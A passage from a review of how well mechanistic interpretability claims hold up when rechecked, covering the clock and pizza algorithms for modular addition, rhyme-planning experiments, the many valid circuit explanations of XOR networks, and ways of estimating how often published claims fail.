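Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP patch reduced the preference for the right name by nearly half but reversed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent in the residual stream. They regard 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the search could succeed by learning to return the other prompt's answer. Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect is strongest with very little data. Both sides accept that such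 a patch is not evidence that the MLP stores the fact, but they disagree about whether the method or its use is at fault.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Distributed alignment search is part of a wider approach to testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, maps each of its variables to part of the network, and checks whether editing that part changes the network's output as editing the variable would change the algorithm's. The map is usually simple, such as a rotation of the activations. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can be matched to a network, even one with random weights.

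This kind of argument depends on assumptions about the network as well as the map. The first is that no two inputs produce the same activations in the layer under study. The activations then identify the input, so some function can calculate any variable of any algorithm from them, whether or not the network uses that variable. The second is that the later layers can produce every output the algorithm might require. The map can then "edit" a variable by producing activations that lead to the required output. Neither assumption requires the network to have learned the task, and the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

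The argument does not apply to a search limited to maps that are a single direction or a rotation. A good match found with one of these maps is still evidence, but only because the map is simple. The random MLP shows that even a single direction can be too flexible if the search trains it only on the outputs.

### Planning a rhyme

The current claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes rests on an edit that worked only at one point in the text. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems,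 adding a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using open cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the edit again worked at only one position, but that position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word. Editing at the line break did not affect the rhyme. The added word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was far weaker, so the single effective position is not in itself a sign of planning.

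These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, when there was nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also stopped them at the line break and let the model write the whole last line. With the smaller of two transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The edit changed the next word but not the rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about."

Jacopin also ran a test that did not use features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line, and replaced all the activations at the line break in one poem with those from the other. The fourth line ended with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the swap. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent.

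These results don't refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin describes as 100 to 1,000 times larger than the open models. Jacopin cites Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family and argued that it emerges with scale. A small model may select its rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word, while a larger one plans ahead.

The two studies also searched for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to the features that led to it. Jacopin had no tool for this and searched for features whose output favours a rhyming word, which tends to find features that produce a word immediately. Swapping all activations avoids this problem, but that test covers only one model because Llama 3.2 1B did not rhyme reliably enough to test. Jacopin interprets the results as a limit on where the effect occurs, and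 says they reproduce the shape of the original result but not its mechanism.

Later work has shown that changing an answer by editing a layer does not show that the layer stores the fact, and that tracing does not reliably reveal the best layer to edit. The claim about knowledge neurons holds only in a narrower form, because the neurons shift probabilities but seldom decide the answer. When the map between an algorithm and a network is unrestricted, a matching algorithm is not a unique explanation of the network. The finding that middle MLPs matter for recalling facts still stands as an average over many facts. The finding that the residual stream has a direction for name position also stands, as does the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes, although nobody outside Anthropic has checked the rhyming claim from end to end. That claim also rests on editing, but an edit that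 must work several words in advance, and only at one position, is less likely to succeed by accident than one that only has to change the answer.

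## Algorithms read from the weights of small networks

An edit tests one part of a network at a time. In a very small network, researchers can try to work out the whole computation from the weights, write it as a formula, and compare the formula with all of the network's outputs. Few interpretability claims have had better evidence than the ones made this way, so whether they held up matters most to the pessimistic argument. If later work had shown them to be false, there would be little reason to trust claims about large models, which nobody can check as thoroughly.

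### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but got the others wrong. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

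Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add their angles. With p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and w = 2π/7 (about 51°), the procedure is this:

1. Turn each number n into the point (cos wn, sin wn). The number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78).
2. Combine the two points with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2.
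3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

The first row of the table shows these logits, the second shows the result of the same calculation with the angles doubled, and the third shows the sum of the first two.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2π/7 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
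| w = 4π/7 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both rows peak at c = 2, but their other values partly cancel when added, so the right answer leads by 1.60 instead of 0.38. Combining frequencies matters more when p is larger. With p = 113 and only w = 2π/113, the right answer would lead its neighbours by 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

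### Checking the formula

They had four kinds of evidence. The network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

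The fourth kind of evidence came from ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the network do worse than random guessing. So this network, unlike GPT-2 small with its backup heads, had no other way to get the right answer.

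Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study training. They measured how well saved copies of the network did with only the five frequencies and how well they did without them. The circular algorithm took shape gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the algorithm as an established result and calls grokking the setting in which such measures have been demonstrated most completely. It also notes that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished network, so the measures describe a transition after the fact and do not forecast it.

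### A second algorithm for the same sums

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can do the same sums with a different algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm starts with the same two points on the circle but takes the point halfway between them.

The midpoint of the points for 3 and 6 is (−0.14, −0.17). The midpoint for 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is the point for 1, (0.62, 0.78). These two midpoints lie on a straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line. Each sum has its own line, and the network has to determine which line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

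The midpoint lies at the angle w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives w(a+b) in either case. Ordinary neurons can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which is harder for a layer that only adds numbers and sets negative totals to zero.

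The pizza algorithm's logits are

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and for 3 and 6 it is |cos(−3π/7)|, or about 0.22. Both algorithms still choose 2, but the pizza's margin depends on which pair of numbers it receives:

| Numbers to add (p = 7) | Difference | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
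|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues tested for this in two networks with p = 59, a standard transformer and one that gave the same fixed attention weight to every position. They divided the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs. The ratio should be near 0 for a pizza network and higher for a clock. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

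Another test compares the gradients for the two inputs. Moving either of two points shifts their midpoint in the same way, so these gradients should match in a pizza network. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the standard one. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 75 per cent.

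The clock's formula is a factor of the pizza's, so a researcher who knew only the clock would have found that it fitted a pizza network fairly well, at 75 per cent, and might have accepted the wrong algorithm. Philosophers of science worry more generally about unconceived alternatives, the rival explanations nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues' 95 per cent fit is better, but they had no rival formula to compare it with.

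Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks in which attention was partly fixed and partly free. The clock algorithm was more common when attention had more freedom, and the pizza algorithm when it had less, but most of the networks used neither. By a strict measure of circularity, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in a circle, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to later work. These results narrow any claim that networks in general learn to add on a circle, but they don't overturn the analysis of Nanda and colleagues' own network.

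### Attempts to unify the clock and the pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are versions of one. They compared the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two groups have one member in common.

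A prime number such as 7 or 113 can't be split up in this way, but McCracken and colleagues found that neurons do something similar with approximate cosets. In the example with p = 7, suppose the answer is 2. A neuron following a wave of frequency 1 that peaks at 2 is active for the answers 1, 2 and 3. One with frequency 3 and the same peak is active for 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 activates both neurons. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 count as close together at frequency 3 because they come one after another when you count round the circle in steps of 5 (4, 2, 0).

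McCracken and colleagues used this account to predict how many frequencies a network needs. They proved that the number grows only with the logarithm of p, even if the frequencies are random. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for p = 113 to give a 90% chance that the right answer's logit leads by more than a tenth of its own value. Nanda and colleagues' network had five. When McCracken and colleagues trained clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention over a wide range of p, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well.

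They also found that most neurons in the first layer receive a sum of two waves, one for each input. Networks without attention stayed 100 per cent accurate when fitted waves of this kind replaced the neurons' inputs. Deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a general method for searching a road network, which programmers can implement by storing the list of places to visit in different ways. The clock and the pizza match at that level of description, but their details can still differ. Any description can be made to cover more cases by leaving things out, but this one has in its favour that it still predicted something new, the number of frequencies.

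*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, argues that the details differ little. The team downloaded the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the neurons. In both networks, the inputs for one frequency formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm should have produced points on the edge of a circle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the pizza algorithm.

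They give a mathematical reason. Suppose that each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the only information the whole group of neurons receives is the midpoint of the two points. If the shifts are unrelated, the group receives both points separately, which gives a doughnut-shaped surface. In neither case does it receive the clock's combined point. In hundreds of trained networks, the transformers with fixed attention and those with free attention had almost the same distribution of shifts, with most neurons close to φ = ψ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

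That conclusion is broader than the evidence. It relies on a comparison of the neurons' inputs, whereas Zhong and colleagues' main tests measured outputs and gradients, so two networks can be alike by one measure and different by the other. The theorem also assumes that each neuron receives a simple sum of two waves, which in transformers holds well only in the first layer. The result is still evidence against the idea that attention does all the multiplying before the signal reaches the neurons.

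Nanda and colleagues had attributed that step to the attention and neuron layers together, so most of their account is compatible with the new one. They fitted the neurons' activations with formulas that contain products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs with plain sums. Both descriptions may be correct, because the neurons set negative inputs to zero, and doing this to a sum of two waves creates product terms.

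### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of shuffling three cards form another. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn one algorithm for all groups. As McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm, the network represents each operation as a matrix and combines two operations by multiplying their matrices. In the special case of modular addition, the operations rotate a point around a circle.

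In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues published a rival account. According to McCracken and colleagues, they studied networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. Such a network sorts shuffles into sets, for example by where they move a certain card, and works out the answer from the sets the two shuffles belong to.

The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound. A standard matrix for a shuffle of three cards has a 1 in row 2, column 1 if the shuffle moves the first card to the second place, and a 0 there otherwise. A neuron that tracks this number follows a matrix entry, as Chughtai's account requires, but it also picks out a coset, because it is active for exactly those shuffles that move the first card to the second place. Multiplying two such matrices doesn't separate the accounts either, because each term in the product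 checks whether the first shuffle moves a card to a certain place and the second moves it on from there. The accounts differ more clearly when the same shuffles are written as matrices containing fractions and negative numbers.

McCracken and colleagues write that Stander's result refuted the claim of universality. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a milder account in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They report that Wilson Wu and colleagues, in a third paper, put both explanations in one framework and found each partly correct. They add that the two earlier studies could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. These verdicts are compatible, since the matrix account can describe part of what a network does without being the one algorithm that all such networks learn.

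McCracken and colleagues build on the coset account by treating cosets as a special case of their approximate cosets, and conjecture that every network trained on a group will use one or the other. They examined only modular addition themselves and relied on Stander's study for shuffles, so the conjecture remains untested for the many groups in between. It is also the second universal algorithm proposed for groups within three years, after a first that did not hold up.

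Lan and colleagues use the episode to argue for a public system in which researchers would keep reviewing claims after they are published. Both original papers had passed peer review, and someone who read only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In these disputes, someone happened to think of a rival explanation. Méloux and colleagues instead used networks small enough for a computer to search for every rival. They distinguished two ways of explaining a network. In circuit research, researchers usually look for the parts responsible for a behavior and then work out what those parts compute. With methods such as distributed alignment search, they start with an algorithm and then look for the parts that carry it out.

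Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two versions always give the same final answer, but when both inputs are 1, the two intermediate steps in brackets give 1 and 1 in the first version and 0 and 0 in the second.

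Méloux and colleagues first tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed all the ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. They then took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose activations they could swap with exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 sets of matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' argument that almost any algorithm can be matched to a network required maps of unlimited complexity, but here simple ones were enough.

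These totals are large partly because of the counting method. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by one unneeded connection would count separately. But the search also missed some explanations, because it skipped larger circuits in the later experiments and never assigned one logical step to several neurons.

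XOR is also so simple, with only four combinations of inputs, that an explanation has few conditions to satisfy. One would expect a network that does more to have fewer rival explanations, but the evidence is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, though not significantly beyond four. But it rose steeply with the size of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

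They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These results are a strong argument against the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied, but a weaker one against Nanda and colleagues' claim, which passed additional tests. A circuit in the XOR study only had to give the right answers by itself. Nanda and colleagues also removed the parts they considered essential and found that nothing else in the network could replace them, and their formula had to fit more than a million logits instead of four answers. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria, including a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough,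 because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

### Explanations that are equivalent

An explanation can be true without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Similarly, researchers can group equivalent explanations of a network and claim only what they have in common. For example, "the network adds numbers using waves of a few frequencies" can be true of two networks that use different frequencies.

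This reply needs a rule for deciding which versions are equivalent. Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026) proposed that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva can apply this rule to two networks without knowing what either interpretation is. They make variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the behaviour, then compare the activations. The interpretations probably differ if a variant is reliably more similar to its original network than to the other, and probably match if it is equally likely to be closer to either one. The score runs from 0 for a clear difference to 1 for no detectable difference.

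The test of the method used transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high for similarity. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks compared with counting networks scored 0.01. So the method can recover known differences between algorithms and their rough size.

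On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. The results are not fully independent, though, because Sun and Toneva used those same circuits to decide which components they could change. If a circuit omits a component that matters, which can easily happen when there are backup heads, the variants may no longer work the same way as the original.

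The rule covers a modular addition network whose frequencies change between training runs, as long as the claim doesn't name the frequencies. It does not make the two versions of XOR one explanation. Someone could build a network whose only intermediate steps are "A or B" and "A and B", and that network would not implement the other version. When one trained network passes the tests for both versions, the tests don't show which it uses, or whether it uses either.

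The claim that Nanda and colleagues' transformer adds numbers with waves of a few frequencies still stands. Later work showed that not all networks learn this "clock" algorithm. Networks of other designs use midpoints, as in the "pizza" algorithm, or arrangements that nobody has yet explained. Researchers now dispute whether, and how much, the clock and the pizza differ. Later work also refuted the claim that networks use one matrix algorithm for every group, though part of that claim still holds alongside the coset account. In tiny logic networks, more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. Researchers still support claims about small networks by fitting formulas to weights and activations and checking them by ablation, but they now test these claims on hundreds of networks instead of a few. Claims about large language models rarely have evidence this good.

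## How often claims fail when they are checked

The pessimistic argument depends on a failure rate. A list of overturned claims, however long, does not provide one because it omits the claims that survived retesting and those that nobody retested.

Psychologists have come closer to measuring how often published claims fail. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes how the Open Science Collaboration repeated one hundred studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Statistically significant effects, meaning effects too large to put down easily to chance, appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats. In 2026 another team retested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 social and behavioural science journals, and 151 of them (55.1 per cent) again gave a significant result in the original direction. Both teams started from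 a defined body of published work instead of a collection of known failures. Interpretability seems to have no comparable project.

### The missing denominator

Researchers have published far more interpretability claims than anyone has retested. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts on the mechanisms inside AI models. If each makes three or four claims, there are roughly 40,000 to 50,000 in total, though that is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

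Suppose that researchers have checked a share c of all claims and that a share f of those failed. The overall failure rate is lowest if every unchecked claim is true and highest if every one is false:

cf ≤ overall failure rate ≤ cf + (1 − c)

If, hypothetically, researchers checked 20 per cent of claims and 60 per cent of those failed, the overall failure rate would be between 12 and 92 per cent. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of claims left unchecked. A higher failure rate among the checked claims raises both bounds but does not bring them closer together. If researchers had checked 1,000 of 45,000 claims, the bounds would be about 98 percentage points apart.

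Random selection avoids this problem. If researchers drew 100 claims at random and 60 failed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall failure rate would be about 50 to 70 per cent, whether the sample came from 1,000 claims or 45,000. We would therefore learn more about the overall rate from 100 random claims than from 1,000 chosen because they looked interesting.

### Which claims get rechecked

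Researchers retested the indirect object circuit and the sentiment neuron because these were famous, and other claims because something about them looked wrong, so the retested claims are not a random sample. A preference for doubtful claims can greatly distort the apparent failure rate, as another hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are false, that researchers recheck 30 per cent of the false claims but only 10 per cent of the true ones, and that every recheck gives the right answer. Then 56 per cent of the rechecked claims fail, although only 30 per cent of all the claims are false. If researchers publish 90 per cent of the refutations but only 30 per cent of the confirmations, the failure rate among published rechecks rises to about 79 per cent.

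| Claims | False | True | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published claims | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Rechecked | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Rechecked, with the result published | 81 | 21 | 79% |

Fewer than one in three claims are false, but someone who read every published recheck would conclude that about four in five are.

Confirmations probably go unpublished more often than refutations, though there seem to be no figures on this for interpretability. A paper reporting that an old result still holds offers reviewers little new. Many confirmations also appear inside papers about something else, as when researchers who needed induction heads for a new experiment looked for and found them. A count of papers devoted to retesting would miss these.

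Selection could also make the failure rate of famous claims lower than average, since they may have had better evidence than most from the start. Refutations are not easy to publish either. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) calls for workshops, special issues and conference tracks for negative results, and notes that a 2011 special issue on unexpected results had no successor. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a regular place for papers that correct earlier ones. If both confirmations and refutations are hard to publish, the published record could overstate or understate the failure rate, and there is no obvious way to correct for this afterwards.

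### Claims worded more strongly than the evidence

The nearest thing to a survey of the field measures wording instead of truth. In February 2026 Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reported a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed both the method and the wording of each claim on a ladder of causal evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised:

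1. Association: sentiment can be read off the activations in layer 12.
2. Intervention: changing those activations changes the output.
3. Counterfactual: for this particular prompt, the output would have been different if the activations had been different.

The researchers also put claims that a part is necessary, or is the only mechanism, on the third rung. They counted a gap whenever the wording was on a higher rung than the method. If someone trains a linear probe to read sentiment from a layer and writes that the model "encodes" sentiment there, the gap is two rungs. If someone patches a few attention heads and calls them "the circuit", the gap is one rung.

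Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63 per cent. Most gaps were one rung. The average rate was highest in papers about circuits, at 64 per cent, and lowest in those about practical applications, at 35 per cent. The wording was no more cautious in the body of a paper than in its abstract.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight, and people checked 43 of them against the original papers. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rescored all 186 claims from a fixed set of instructions. The share of claims in which they found a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent, and Opus 4.5 found only 41.9 per cent this time. The interval of 44 to 63 per cent accounts for chance variation in which papers were sampled, but not for this disagreement about how to score the claims. The researchers also did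 not choose the papers at random.

The rate depends heavily on how strictly one reads words like "encodes". The annotators' instructions put the word on the top rung, but a checklist for authors at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only associative evidence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" loosely, and that researchers who write "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. The rate fell to 47 per cent when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on such conventions. They had also scored "may encode" as "encodes", because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away.

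They warn that the gap rate "should not be cited as evidence that mechanistic interpretability findings are untrustworthy". In one of their examples, an unnamed but well-known paper used stronger language than its methods supported, although several groups have independently replicated its findings. The survey is more relevant to the verdict "narrowed", because a claim that goes beyond its evidence can fail a later test of its literal wording even when the original experiment was sound.

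Joshi and colleagues looked for evidence of replication in citations, forum posts and reports of problems with published code, and classified each claim as replicated, partly replicated, not replicated or never tested. But they report no replication rate, and their analysis program has the relevant tables switched off. Any rate calculated from these classifications would cover only claims that somebody had chosen to retest.

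In a second audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. To infer one explanation from an experiment, a researcher has to assume that certain alternatives are false, such as a backup component taking over when another is removed. Lin and Liu examined ten papers chosen to represent four kinds of method, and none had a section setting out such assumptions. The papers tended to present a good score for faithfulness or readability as if it established the cause. Two people then coded 30 papers and found the same general pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. A claim without such a section may still be true, but it is harder to retest because a critic has to guess the assumptions behind it.

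### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Nobody knows the right answer for most published claims, so researchers have also tested their methods on cases where they do. The simplest is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used the standard analysis of the time to look for brain regions that responded to the emotions shown. The analysis found some because it tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50.

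Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT. They randomized its weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on. Even a random network keeps words such as "awful" and "wonderful" distinct, so the probe's success, unlike the salmon's brain activity, was probably not a fluke.

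They propose a statistical test to keep researchers from crediting such results to training. Researchers would apply the same method to many randomised copies of a network and accept a finding only if the trained network's result stands out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe on the trained network is right 80 per cent of the time, while 99 random copies average 70 per cent and none exceeds 74. The chance of the trained network coming first among the 100 by luck is

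p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01

so the finding survives. But the evidence that training contributed something is now a difference of 10 points, not the 30 points by which the probe beat a coin toss. When Méloux and colleagues applied their version of the test to probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

They call this test a very low bar. Like the randomisation test for saliency maps, it shows only whether a finding depends on training. They mainly object that the evidence often fits many explanations equally well.

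Experiments on random networks measure how often a method produces a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. This false-alarm rate is not the share of published claims that are false, which also depends on how many of the claims were true to begin with.

### Systems whose workings are known

A harder test uses a system that does something real and whose workings are already known. In the best-known example, published in 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor. They studied only one chip, and the methods were designed for brains, so the experiment is a reason to be wary of plausible explanations but can't be used to estimate how often explanations of neural networks fail.

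In October 2026 Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the score that researchers most often use to judge circuits. They used ten small models from InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial networks with known mechanisms, and four tasks in ordinary language models with published circuits. They altered each known or published circuit by removing some components and adding the same number of others, which gave them many circuits of equal size. For each one they measured two things:

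- Faithfulness: how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's when something else replaces the signals from outside the circuit.
- Held-out agreement: how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, mistakes included.

Choosing the more faithful of two circuits selects the worse one when the other agrees with the model more often. The table shows how often this happened in comparisons between pairs of altered circuits. The signals outside the circuit came from another prompt or an average over many prompts, or were set to zero.

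| Task | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

When signals were replaced with those from another prompt, the errors were fairly rare and mostly small. In the indirect object task, the wrongly chosen circuit agreed with the model 2.75 percentage points less often on average. When signals were replaced with zeros, the score for the year-comparison task was no better than chance, and choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by about 25 points. In some InterpBench models, an altered circuit got a higher faithfulness score than the true one while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour.

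Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacement signals. The components inside the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, so a circuit can score well because it handles those unusual inputs well. Restoring some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors corrected the ranking in 96 of them. The researchers had picked those 100 cases, so the result supports their explanation but does not show how much of the problem it accounts for.

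The first column makes the score look better than it is, since the experiment also measured held-out agreement with signals from another prompt. Agreement is also only a partial test of whether a circuit is correct, because a circuit can give the right answers through the wrong mechanism. The experiment therefore shows how often two imperfect measures disagree.

Any count of failures must allow for rechecks that are themselves wrong. Geng and colleagues tested four popular tools for finding circuits by comparing pairs of circuits from the same tool. Faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the tool. A researcher who retests a published circuit with such a score could reject a good circuit or uphold a bad one.

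### Replication by AI agents

Retesting thousands of claims by hand would take too long, so some researchers use AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. They tried it on 30 projects. In ten, another agent had tried to replicate established results, including the indirect object circuit, induction heads and modular addition. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The last ten were human researchers' published papers and code.

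More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility. This is not a failure rate for interpretability, because agents did two thirds of the projects and the checklist had many items, including whether any piece of code was redundant. A project passed an item only if the evaluating agent passed it in three separate runs. Human projects passed 78.9 per cent of individual items, replications by agents 75.0 per cent, and open-ended projects by agents 75.7 per cent.

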